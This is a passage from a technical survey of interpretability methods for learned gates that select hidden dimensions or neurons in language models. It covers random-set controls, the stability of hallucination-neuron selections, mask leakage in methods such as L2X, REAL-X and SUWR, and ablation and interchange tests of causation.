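| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The bottom-ranked neurons are almost useless, so the ranking does measure something, but random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked ones. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many top-ranked neurons carry overlapping information. Rating neurons one at a time doesn't reveal this overlap, while a random set contains a wider variety of neurons. A gate trained on the loss of the whole set should select fewer overlapping neurons, so the result may understate what a trained gate could do.

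They then shrank the sets to between 4 and 256 neurons and compared each with 250 random sets from the same layers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size, with the largest margins at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, selection helped Mistral up to 64 neurons and Llama up to 128 but didn't help Qwen at any size.

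*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage with very small sets. Its probe also predicted false answers from feed-forward neurons, but used an L1 penalty to select them. In six language models, the probe kept between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons, about 35 in Gemma 3 4B. On TriviaQA, it was 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate than a probe on the same number of random neurons. For Mistral 7B, the accuracies were 78.4% and 61.7%.

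The selected neurons' advantage over random ones mostly carried over to other kinds of questions. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the selected neurons scored 43.1% and the random ones 50.6%.

Gao and colleagues called the selected units hallucination neurons, or H-neurons. They also amplified the neurons' activations in the running models, which generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. The selection thus passed both a random-k control and an intervention test, which makes it a good case for checking whether a successful selection is also unique.

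### Would a second run keep the same dimensions?

A learned set of dimensions can beat every random set it is compared with even when many other sets would do equally well. Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 dimensions, of which only 20 are useful, and these form ten pairs of exact copies. With k = 10, the best masks keep one dimension from each pair. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such masks, all equally accurate. A random set of ten contains only 0.2 useful dimensions on average, so each of the 1,024 masks would easily pass a random-k control.

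If the gate is trained twice, the two runs keep the same copy from each pair half the time, so they share about five dimensions. Together they keep about 15 different dimensions, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 1/3. In 89% of cases the runs share between three and seven dimensions, so the similarity lies between 0.18 and 0.54. The chance that both runs produce the same mask is one in 1,024.

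Whether an overlap of 1/3 is high depends on the size of the hidden state. Two random sets of ten out of 1,000 dimensions share 0.1 dimensions on average, so 1/3 is strong evidence that both runs found the useful pairs. But if the hidden state consisted of only the 20 useful dimensions, two random sets of ten would share about five, and 1/3 would be no better than chance. The overlap expected by chance is roughly p/(2 − p), where p = k/d is the share of dimensions kept.

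If we count each pair of copies as a single unit, the two runs agree perfectly, because both keep one copy from every pair. The low similarity shows only that the gate selects arbitrarily between copies.

### Five checks on hallucination neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether H-neurons are unique in this sense. They repeated the selection with stricter labels, sampling ten answers to each question and keeping only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 feed-forward neurons, the L1 probe selected ten for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ's biomedical questions and four for NQ-Open's web questions.

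The probes predicted false answers well on BioASQ (AUROC 0.97), fairly well on TriviaQA (0.82) and poorly on NQ-Open (0.63). Cavus and colleagues then applied five checks. The table gives the four that measure correlation or overlap.

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does each selected neuron correlate strongly (above 0.7 in size) with an unselected one? | More than about 30% do | 19 of 22 do |
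| Do fits on resampled training data select the same neurons? | Mean Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | 0.47 (TriviaQA), 0.69 (BioASQ), 0.45 (NQ-Open) |
| Are they also the top neurons of a probe with an L2 penalty? | Overlap below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Do different datasets lead to the same neurons? | Jaccard similarity near 0 | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 for the three pairs of datasets |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share about six neurons. That is far more than chance would produce with 348,160 neurons to select from, but about four neurons in each set are still missing from the other.

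The L1 penalty helps explain these numbers. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), so small quirks in the data determine which neuron the probe keeps. The L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 4, 2 and 4, so an L2 probe splits the weight evenly. If a signal has many copies, the L2 probe gives each a small weight, and none may reach the top of its list. The two lists can therefore disagree even when both probes use the same signal.

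The fifth check was an intervention, and its results are weaker than they first appear. Switching off the nine neurons selected in another TriviaQA run lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. The drop with the selected neurons was statistically significant compared with no intervention, but the test did not compare them with the random neurons. In MedGemma, a medical version of the same model, switching off seven selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while switching off random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

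The neurons selected for NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 when applied to BioASQ. Two separate sets of neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal. A few neurons did recur across datasets and models. For example, neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for TriviaQA in Gemma and for BioASQ in both Gemma and MedGemma.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probe detects false answers but doesn't locate a unique set of neurons responsible for them. They tested only two closely related models and describe their thresholds as rules of thumb.

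### Which checks suit a Gumbel gate?

Copies should cause a similar problem for a Gumbel top-k gate, even though it has no L1 penalty. Keeping both copies wastes one of the k places, so training favours keeping only one. Random noise early in training can put either copy ahead. The scorer then learns to rely on that copy, which raises its gate logit further.

The correlation check therefore still applies, because it depends on the hidden state and not on how the dimensions were selected. But it may not be strict enough for hidden states, because a kept dimension can have no close copy and still be predictable from fifty dropped ones together. Takeshita and colleagues found that weaker correlations didn't make half-size embeddings any worse, which is a reason for caution here. A better check would be to try predicting each kept dimension from all the dropped ones.

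Researchers can resample the data for a Gumbel gate as they would for an L1 probe, but that isn't enough. An L1 probe trained on fixed data has little randomness, whereas a Gumbel gate's mask also depends on the noise, starting logits and cooling schedule. Researchers should therefore train the gate several times on the same data as well as on resampled data. The masks are easy to compare because they all select k dimensions. For an input-dependent gate, researchers would need to compare the masks for each input and then average the results.

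One way to test this is to train the gate again without the k dimensions it kept. If the second mask does as well as the first, other dimensions would have done as well. The comparison between L1 and L2 has no exact counterpart here. One could compare the mask with a ranking from a scorer that uses every dimension, but this is less direct, and a low overlap would be hard to interpret because a good dimension can rank low when other dimensions duplicate it.

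Intervening on random dimensions is a valid control for any selection method. Comparing datasets works for a fixed gate if the model stays the same. Comparing models makes sense only if one is derived from the other, as MedGemma is from Gemma. If two models were each trained from scratch, there is no reason to expect dimension 1,874 to play the same role in both.

### A network adapts to its gate

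These checks are easiest to interpret when the model is frozen. If the rest of the network trains with the gate, it can move information into the dimensions the gate keeps. Which dimensions the gate selects then matters less, and random gates become hard to outperform.

*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) measured this effect with gates on attention. These gates select which positions in a text each word can draw information from, rather than selecting hidden dimensions. The main experiments used a small language model with 31 million parameters. The table gives its perplexity with a learned gate and with a fixed random gate. Without a gate, perplexity was 37.3.

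| Training | Learned gate | Random gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and model together | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Gate only, model frozen | 37.3 | 46.9 |

When the gate and the model were trained together, learning the mask improved perplexity by only 2%. Aquino-Michaels calls this routing absorption and proposes that the model can adapt to almost any mask faster than the gate can find a good one, because it has about 80 times as many parameters.

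The frozen comparison overstates what selection can achieve, because these gates were soft. A hard mask that kept the 64 most-attended of 512 positions gave a perplexity of 46.0, much worse than the learned gate's 37.3. The learned gate must therefore have let through far more information than 64 positions carry. Part of its advantage over the random gate probably came from learning to block less information.

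An experiment on a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, gives better evidence of adaptation. Aquino-Michaels put gates on all 28 layers and varied how many layers had trainable attention weights.

| Trainable layers | Learned gate | Random gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 42.3 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 23.1 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 6.9 |

The learned gate's perplexity barely changed, while the random gate's fell by more than half. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because the model adapted to a random mask.

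Adaptation also makes a model depend on its particular mask. Aquino-Michaels trained new gates to predict each model's 64 most-attended positions, one gate on a normal model and the other on a model that had been trained with a soft gate. The two gates predicted these positions about equally well, but with hard masks the normal model had a perplexity of 48.6 and the adapted model had 601.6.

Training with random masks didn't solve the problem. A model trained with a fresh Gumbel-softmax mask at every step had a perplexity of 78.2 even with the mask removed, about twice that of a normally trained model. Gradually reducing the noise might work better, but Aquino-Michaels didn't test that.

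The same thing could easily happen with a gate on hidden dimensions, since earlier layers can learn to write useful information into any dimension. This would fit the SMEC results, in which the gate alone added very little to Matryoshka training. If the gate trains with the whole network, the random-k control should retrain the whole network too, with a fixed random mask. Testing random masks on a network that has already adapted to the gate would make the gate look better than it is.

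If the layers below the gate stay frozen, the model has much less room to adapt. The scorer can change its weights, but it can't recover information that the kept dimensions don't contain. A learned mask that clearly beats random ones in this setting indicates which dimensions held the information.

### A control without hidden states

Good performance may not require hidden dimensions at all. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled four answers to each logic question in a set and used a probe on the model's hidden states to pick one. On the 39 test questions whose sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, the probe picked a right answer 34 times. Random picks would have been right 23 times on average.

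Kirin then built a selector that used no hidden states, only the answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer contained a final-answer line and whether it had hit the length limit. It picked a right answer 35 times. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one of the four answers was unreadable, usually because the model had run out of space, and unreadable answers could not count as right. In 26 cases, avoiding them was enough to guarantee a right pick.

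Next, Kirin resampled until every question had four readable answers. On 32 such questions, the probe was right 27 times and the simple selector 24 times, against 20.7 expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's advantage over the selector ran from −6 to +25 percentage points, so this test doesn't show whether the hidden states helped.

This probe had no gate, but a gate in front of it would have had the same problem. The gate could have kept the same few dimensions in every run, and they could have outperformed every random set, because they encode the answer's length. Someone might then have mistaken them for dimensions that represent sound reasoning. Only a control built on simple, visible features guards against this mistake.

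The result of such a control can depend on which features it includes. In another experiment, Kirin used a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether an answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used the model's confidence in its own tokens. Adding six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, raised the baseline to 0.68 as well.

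The probe did better than this baseline at comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where the question's difficulty can't help tell them apart. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier that used only the words in those 48 tokens reached 75%.

### Can a set be right without being unique?

Cavus and colleagues say that their results refine the H-neuron claim rather than refute it. They see the selected neurons as a small sample from a larger group that carries the signal. Derogar Odolou and colleagues similarly describe their neurons as "efficient coordinates" rather than the only carriers of the information.

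This is a reasonable reply. If a nurse has two accurate thermometers and uses one, the nurse relied on that one, even though the other would have given the same reading. Similarly, a scorer with a built-in gate uses only the dimensions the gate keeps, even though other masks would work equally well.

The reply is weaker for an after-the-fact gate, because the frozen model may use both copies of a signal while the mask selects only one. The mask then shows which information is sufficient, but not everywhere the model reads it. Switching off the selected dimension might leave the choice unchanged, because the model still has the other copy.

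It also matters whether the alternative sets carry the same information. In the toy scorer, dimension 5 equals 3 minus dimension 4 for all three documents, and the two have opposite weights. Keeping dimensions 1 and 5 instead of 1 and 4 therefore adds 3 to every score, and A wins for the same reason under both masks.

Dimensions 1 and 2 also rank A first, with B second. Dimensions 4 and 5 rank A first too, but with C second. The two masks contain different information, and each is enough to explain why A won. Someone who saw only one of them would have a true but partial account, and could wrongly predict how the scorer would treat a new document that was strong in dimension 1 and weak in the others.

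Researchers can tell the two situations apart by checking how well the dimensions from one run predict those from another. If the prediction is good, it makes sense to describe the whole group of interchangeable dimensions instead of one run's list. If it is poor, the choice has more than one sufficient basis, and a single mask shows only one of them.

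## Can the mask itself carry the answer?

The mask can carry the answer if the gate computes a new mask for each input and trains together with the scorer. Such a gate reads the whole hidden state, so it can compute the answer and encode it for the scorer in which dimensions it keeps, whatever their values.

Suppose a model recognises handwritten digits and k = 1. The gate could keep dimension 7 whenever the digit is a 7, dimension 3 whenever it is a 3, and so on. The scorer then only needs to check which position isn't zero. It outputs "7" whether the value there is 0.3 or −12, so the value in dimension 7 may carry no information about whether the digit is a 7.

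*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found almost exactly this in L2X, the method that trains a gate together with a second network. L2X classified 96.0% of digit images correctly from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network that used all 784. A scorer that had not trained with the gate classified only 11.4% correctly from the same pixels, about what guessing would achieve.

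### How much fits in a mask

A gate that keeps k of d dimensions can produce (d choose k) different masks, so each mask can carry up to

log₂ (d choose k)

bits. For d = 4,096 and k = 32, this is about 266 bits. A choice among ten options needs only 3.3 bits. Even with k = 1 the mask can carry 12 bits, enough to single out one of 4,096 options. For comparison, the 32 kept values take up 512 bits if the program stores each in 16 bits.

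Gumbel noise makes such a code less reliable during training because it sometimes changes the mask. But an input-dependent gate can learn logits large enough to outweigh the noise, and annealing weakens or removes it.

### Why training favours the code

Jethani and colleagues prove a lemma about gates and scorers trained together with a penalty on the number of features kept. If the input determines the class exactly and there are at least as many features as classes, the solution with the lowest loss keeps at most one feature per input.

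The proof starts from the number of masks that keep at most one of the D features, which is D + 1 (one for each feature, plus the empty mask). If there are K classes and K ≤ D, each class can have its own mask, so some gate and scorer can predict perfectly using only these masks. A pair that keeps more features can't predict any better and has a larger penalty, so it can't be optimal.

The argument works because the loss depends only on accuracy and the number of features, so the kept values don't have to matter. A second lemma extends the result to uncertain answers, where each mask stands for a set of class probabilities. With 4,096 dimensions and k = 2, there are 8.4 million masks to assign.

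A top-k gate has no such penalty, since k is fixed. If the values of k dimensions are enough to predict the answer, a gate that doesn't leak can do as well as one that does. Otherwise, only a leaking gate can reach full accuracy. Choosing the smallest k that preserves accuracy is therefore likely to favour gates that leak.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training may not reach. On the digit images, INVASE, which selects a variable number of features, seemed to train poorly and kept mostly the same pixels for every digit.

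A gate can also leak only part of the answer, which is harder to notice. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative next feature. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A gate can read the troponin level, keep the relevant image and drop the blood test, because the scorer can infer the test result from which image it receives. The mask looks sensible but omits troponin, which is a switch feature, meaning one that determines which other features are relevant.

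### Training the scorer on random masks

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the scorer on random masks that keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input. These masks contain no information about the answer, so the scorer has to learn from the feature values. The gate then learns to select features for this scorer, which never adapts to the gate's masks. A scorer trained in the same way can also evaluate other gates, in a test they call EVAL-X. The 11.4% for L2X came from this test.

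The table gives accuracy on the digit images. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X whose gate and scorer train together.

| Method | With its own scorer | With the EVAL-X scorer |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On synthetic data with a switch feature, REAL-X always kept the switch, while the three jointly trained methods kept it between 24% and 62% of the time. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

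The remedy has a drawback, because the scorer must handle random subsets but rarely trains on very sparse ones. With 4,096 dimensions, a random mask keeps about 2,048, with a standard deviation of 32, so the scorer would practically never train on a mask that keeps only 32. Some of the drops in the table may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs instead of leakage, although one pixel could never have identified most digits. REAL-X also kept more irrelevant features. On one synthetic task, these made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

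With a top-k gate, one could instead draw random masks with exactly k ones. The scorer would then train on masks of the right size, but still on only a tiny fraction of all such masks.

Random masks also don't stop every leak. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example that amounts to three fair coins, a, b and c. The label matches coin a 90% of the time when c is heads, and coin b 90% of the time when c is tails. A gate with k = 1 reads all three coins and keeps coin a when c is heads and coin b when c is tails.

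A scorer trained on random masks learns that a alone matches the label 70% of the time (90% when c is heads and 50% when it is tails), and that b alone also matches it 70% of the time. It therefore predicts whatever the kept coin shows, and with this gate it is right 90% of the time. The extra 20 points come from c, which never appears in the mask.

Puli and colleagues prove that masks with the best possible EVAL-X score don't leak. But when a limit on the number of features makes that score unattainable, a leaking gate can score higher than one that doesn't leak. The protection is therefore weakest when k is small, which is when a mask would be easiest to read as an explanation. Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which builds on how much information the selection adds about the label once the kept values are known.

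### A gate that provably doesn't leak

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, show that a gate doesn't leak if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the values that the mask keeps.

Ordinary input-dependent top-k gates break this rule because they compare logits computed from the whole hidden state. Even simply keeping the largest activations, which requires no training, breaks it because the mask reveals that every dropped value is smaller than every kept one.

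Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), follows the rule by selecting features in rounds:

1. Start with every feature masked.
2. Choose a feature using only the values revealed so far, and reveal its value.
3. Either stop or choose another feature. Never drop one that has already been revealed.

A feature that stays masked can't have influenced any of these decisions, so the mask contains no information about its value. In the coin example, SUWR could reveal c first and then a or b. It would be right 90% of the time with two features, and the mask would include c.

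The first selection is always made without seeing any feature values. If k = 1 and every combination of feature values is possible, a gate without leakage therefore can't adapt to the input. In the coin example, the best it could do is always keep a or always keep b, and be right 70% of the time.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features, where they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network that selects features from tables) all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which is impossible without leakage because two binary values have only four combinations and the label can take six values.

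SUWR stayed just within the limit. On new data from three synthetic tasks with a switch feature, it always kept the switch and had a higher AUROC than the other four methods. On one task, its AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.792 for the next best method. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit.

The main drawback for a gate on hidden dimensions is the number of rounds. Keeping 32 dimensions one at a time takes 32 runs of the gate, although SUWR can reveal several dimensions per round. Training may be the harder part. Oosterhuis and colleagues used a noisy policy gradient, and their largest inputs were images of 784 pixels.

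### Filling the gaps with random values

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, train the gate and scorer together but try to hide the mask from the scorer. Instead of setting dropped features to zero, they replace them with random values from other examples. The scorer's input for feature j is

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) r_j,

where x_j is the real value, r_j is the random replacement, and m_j is a mask value between 0 and 1. No fixed number marks a dropped feature, so the scorer can't simply look for zeros. A penalty on the mask values starts near zero and grows during training, so the network learns to predict before it learns to drop features.

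They criticise REAL-X for training its scorer separately. The scorer has to predict well from any subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. In their experiments, its predictions quickly got worse as the penalty grew and the gate kept fewer features.

The main tests use eleven random features and a yes/no label. In three of the six tasks, the sign of feature 11 determines which other features affect the label. The table shows medians over 20 runs for these three tasks.

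| Method | Important features kept | Share of kept features that were unimportant | Switch feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 97–99% | 3–4% | 100% |
| REAL-X | 88–98% | 4–15% | 100% |
| INVASE | 83–90% | 1–9% | about 51% |
| L2X | 44–53% | 47–65% | about 58% |

The figure for INVASE is close to what theory predicts. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a leaking gate can drop the switch at least as often as the switch is in its most common setting, which is half the time here. The scorer learns that a missing switch means, for example, "positive". When they corrected only this mistake in the INVASE results, INVASE found at least 99.8% of the important features.

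Hide&Seek also trained quickly, taking 5 seconds compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. But with 89 irrelevant features added, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly kept features, fell to between 66 and 77 out of 100 on the three switch tasks. Its average over all six original tasks was 97. This drop matters for hidden states because they have far more than 100 dimensions.

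The protection against leakage is also incomplete. The method draws each replacement value independently, so if features are strongly correlated, a scorer could learn to detect values that don't fit together. Ellinson and colleagues saw no sign of this at correlations up to 0.9. They argue that leakage would be impossible with a hard mask and replacements drawn to fit the kept values.

However, that argument doesn't account for the gate reading the values before it selects them. Suppose one dimension is a coin flip unrelated to a yes/no answer. The gate keeps the flip if it matches the answer, and otherwise lets a new random flip replace it. The scorer then receives a value that matches the answer 75% of the time, because the original matches half the time and the replacement matches in half of the remaining cases. With many such dimensions, a majority vote could recover the answer almost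 every time. The experiments don't show a gate learning this trick, but with only eleven features, a gate has little opportunity to use it.

### Which designs are safe?

A fixed gate can't leak the answer through its mask, because the mask is the same for every input. Earlier layers can still encode the answer in the kept values, but that is a separate problem. SUWR also avoids leakage through the mask, because its masks depend only on values that they reveal.

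REAL-X and Hide&Seek reduce the risk that the mask carries the answer but don't eliminate it. The same is true of fitting a gate to a frozen scorer. The scorer can't learn to decode the answer from the mask, but the gate can still select dimensions that favour a particular answer. In the toy scorer from the first section, keeping only dimension 1 makes document A win, and keeping only dimension 2 makes B win. A gate that reads all the hidden states could produce either result. If a new surrogate is trained with the gate, as in L2X, freezing the original model doesn't help, because the surrogate can learn to decode the mask.

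Attribution scores can have a similar problem even without a trained gate. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) tested twelve scoring methods on small logic problems and found that the order of the scores can contain information about the class.

Whether the mask can carry the answer also depends on the gate's input. Wu and colleagues' search gate computes its mask from the query alone, so the mask can't indicate which candidate document should win. A gate that computes a separate mask for each document from that document's hidden state could much more easily leak the answer, because one bit per document is enough to mark the winner.

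### A test with the values removed

You can test for the simplest kind of leak by replacing the kept values with averages. If the scorer still chooses correctly, it must be using the mask.

```
average = mean hidden state over the training data

for each test input:
    h = its hidden state
    m = gate(h)
    normal_choice = scorer(m * h)
    mask_only_choice = scorer(m * average)

compare how often each choice is correct
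```

In the digit example, a gate that signals the class through its mask would score about the same in both cases. If the mask contains no information about the digit, the second score should be near 10%. A score in between is a warning but doesn't prove leakage, because a gate like SUWR can also produce masks that correlate with the answer. SUWR's masks depend on the kept values, so they add no information beyond those values.

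If a dimension's average is close to zero, the scorer receives nearly the same value whether or not the gate kept it, so a leaking gate may pass the test. In that case, a second test can combine the mask from one input with the hidden state of another input that has a different answer. If the scorer gives the first input's answer, the mask is driving the choice.

The scorer should stay frozen throughout. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) warn in *Don't be fooled* that a model retrained on masked inputs can learn to predict the label from the locations of the removed features. A retrained scorer could therefore rely on information in the mask that the original scorer never used.

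The test doesn't catch every leak. In the coin example, the averages of a and b are the same, so the scorer would do no better than chance and the gate would pass the test. The test is also uninformative when a ranking model uses one mask for all documents, because every document would get the same score.

A second check for these cases leaves the kept values unchanged, replaces the dropped ones with values from another input, and runs the gate again. If the mask changes, it depended on values that it doesn't show. Most input-dependent gates will fail this check to some degree, so it is more useful to measure how often the model's final choice also changes.

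### From input features to hidden dimensions

These experiments used pixels, medical images and tabular data, but the lemma of Jethani and colleagues applies to any vector from which a gate can compute the answer, including a hidden state.

Leakage should be easier in the late hidden states of a language model. A gate on raw pixels has to learn to recognise digits before it can encode them in its mask. Late in a language model, earlier layers have already computed most of what is needed for the answer, so even a one-layer gate may be able to read it off. Hidden states also have more dimensions than most of these experiments used, which gives the gate more masks to use as a code. And because hidden values are almost never exactly zero, the scorer can detect from the zeros exactly which dimensions the gate dropped.

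Selections inside language models can carry a lot of information even when nobody trains them to. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to reconstruct text using only a record of which experts (sub-networks) a language model selected for each token. The network recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This suggests that a mask over hidden dimensions could also carry plenty of information, though it doesn't show that a scorer would use it.

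Leakage would also be harder to notice in hidden dimensions than in pixels. If a gate identifies a digit by keeping a black pixel in the background, a person can see from the image that something is wrong, but they couldn't see this from the hidden dimensions a gate keeps.

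## Do the kept dimensions cause the choice?

With a built-in gate, the kept dimensions cause the choice because they are the only input the scorer receives. With an after-the-fact gate, the frozen model still uses all d dimensions, so researchers have to show by experiment that the kept ones affect its choice.

Even a built-in gate guarantees this only for the kept dimensions as a group. With the mask (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), the toy scorer gives the three documents 5, −1 and −2. Without dimension 4 they would score 6, 2 and 0, and without dimension 1 they would score −1, −3 and −2. Document A scores highest each time, so the choice doesn't depend on either dimension in particular.

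### Removing, keeping and swapping

Suppose someone fits a gate to the full toy scorer, which gives the documents scores of 19, 12 and 10, and the gate keeps dimensions 1 and 4.

A necessity test removes the kept dimensions and checks whether the choice changes. With dimensions 1 and 4 set to zero, the scores are 14, 13 and 12. A's lead over B shrinks from 7 to 1, but A still has the highest score.

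A sufficiency test removes all the other dimensions instead. This gives the same scores as the mask above, so A wins by 6.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an interchange intervention as running a model on a "base" input while fixing some of its internal values to what they would be for a "source" input. In a ranking, two documents can trade values. If A and B trade dimensions 1 and 4, A's hidden state becomes (1, 4, 8, 3, 2) and B's becomes (3, 5, 8, 1, 0). A then scores 13 and B scores 18, so B ranks higher.

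The tests differ a great deal in how many of the ten possible pairs of dimensions pass.

| Test | A pair passes if | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pair | A no longer wins | 0 of 10 |
| Keep only the pair | A still wins | 9 of 10 |
| Trade the pair's values between A and B | B wins | 4 of 10 |

No pair passes the removal test because A's lead comes from several dimensions, and the remaining three always preserve some of it. Trading values has a larger effect because A loses an advantage and B gains it. But dimensions 1 and 3 also pass the trading test as a pair, even though dimension 3 contributes nothing to A's lead. Researchers should therefore test dimensions both individually and together, and report how far the lead moved as well as whether the choice changed.

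Interchange also allows more specific predictions. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how. If some dimensions hold the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, copying their values from a plural sentence into a singular one should make the model predict a plural verb. If the copying only makes the model worse at predicting verbs, the prediction has failed.

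### Zeros, averages and real values

Zeroing a dimension can make it look more important than it is. Suppose a filter accepts only documents with a toy score above 15. Document A scores 19 and passes. Dimension 3 is 8, 8 and 7 in the three documents, so it barely distinguishes them. Setting it to zero drops A's score to 11, and the filter rejects A, but setting it to its average of 7.67 gives A a score of 18.67, which still passes.

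Averaging across the documents removes what is particular to one document and leaves what they all share, so it is the better choice when the outcome depends on a threshold.

Setting a dimension to zero can also push the model towards a particular choice. In a 2021 study of an LSTM, De Cao and colleagues learned which values to write into hidden units to make the model prefer a singular or plural verb. For unit 988, the values were 0.19 for singular and −1.00 for plural. Zero is much closer to the singular value, so zeroing this unit would probably push the model towards a singular verb instead of erasing the information.

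Replacing a dimension's value with its average can mislead too. If a dimension is close to −1 for half of all inputs and close to 1 for the rest, its average is near 0, a value the model may never have produced. Researchers can instead copy the value from a random input and repeat this many times. Each value is then realistic, though its combination with the other dimensions may not be.

### Training a mask on its effects

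Most of the after-the-fact gates described so far learn to predict the model's choice. Differential binary masking trains the mask on the effect of interventions instead. It mixes two hidden states,

h′ = (1 − m) * h_base + m * h_source,

and runs the rest of the frozen model on h′. Here, a one in the mask marks a dimension to overwrite. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) trains such a mask, over directions instead of single dimensions, to minimise

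−(logit of the expected new output) + λ Σ m_i.

The first term rewards masks that change the output as predicted, and the second penalises masks that overwrite too much. A top-k gate could replace the second term. Mueller and colleagues called the method a strong baseline because it performed well when applied to single hidden dimensions.

The method grew out of work on masking inputs. In 2020, De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to mask as many words as possible while keeping the model's output within a set distance of the original. The network took the model's hidden states as input, so it could drop a word only if those states already showed that the word was dispensable. This guards against dropping inputs that the model used, as in the earlier example of counting 8s and 1s. On a version of that task where they knew which hidden states mattered, their method matched the correct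 answer almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for exhaustive search.

Their 2021 study trained masks to change the output. For a sentence where the model prefers one verb form, training minimised

p(preferred form) / p(other form),

with a limit on the number of overwritten units. An extra term discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. Overwriting units at every word, instead of only at the subject, raised the success rate from 89% to 99% and needed only 3.3 units on average, but it disturbed other predictions more than twice as much.

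The selection was only partly stable. When De Cao and colleagues repeated the every-word version 25 times, three units appeared in every run, and three others appeared in 32% to 56% of runs.

This design is limited because training also chooses the values to write in. If those values can be anything, a dimension can change the outcome even if it normally plays no part in it. In the toy scorer, setting dimension 3 of document A to −20 makes A lose, although dimension 3 contributes nothing to A's lead over B. Some of the values learned for the LSTM were −1.00, the lowest value such a unit can take. Swapping in values from real inputs avoids this problem.

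A mask can also change the output for an uninteresting reason. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable x in short arithmetic problems. They used a mask to choose among 1,640 components (attention heads and feed-forward layers), then copied the chosen components' outputs from one problem into another.

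One mask was trained so that, when its selected components were copied from a second problem with a different value of x, the model would give the second problem's answer. Another mask was trained to do this and also to leave the answer unchanged when the components came from a problem with a different operation, such as minus instead of plus. Both masks selected ten components.

| Training goal | Answer follows the new x | Answer ignores the new operation |
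|---|---|---|
| None (no components copied) | 18% | 91% |
| Follow the new x | 93% | 11% |
| Follow the new x, ignore the new operation | 84% | 82% |

The mask with one goal selected mostly late feed-forward layers. Davies and colleagues suggest that these layers write the finished answer, so copying them changes the answer whatever the reason for the difference. The mask with both goals selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle of the model, and one feed-forward layer. This mask also worked on multiplication, which wasn't in the training data.

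A gate on a late hidden state could easily lead to the same mistake, because dimensions that hold a choice the model has already made will pass every test of causation. Adding inputs for which the choice should stay the same makes the gate less likely to keep those dimensions.

### What a probe reads and what a model uses

A dimension can predict an output without causing it, and the reverse is also possible. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two ways of rating a single coordinate of an attention head's output. Information gain measures how much the coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about a label. The ablation effect measures how far the log-probability of the right answer falls when the coordinate is set to zero. The two ratings can disagree because computing information gain doesn't change the model.

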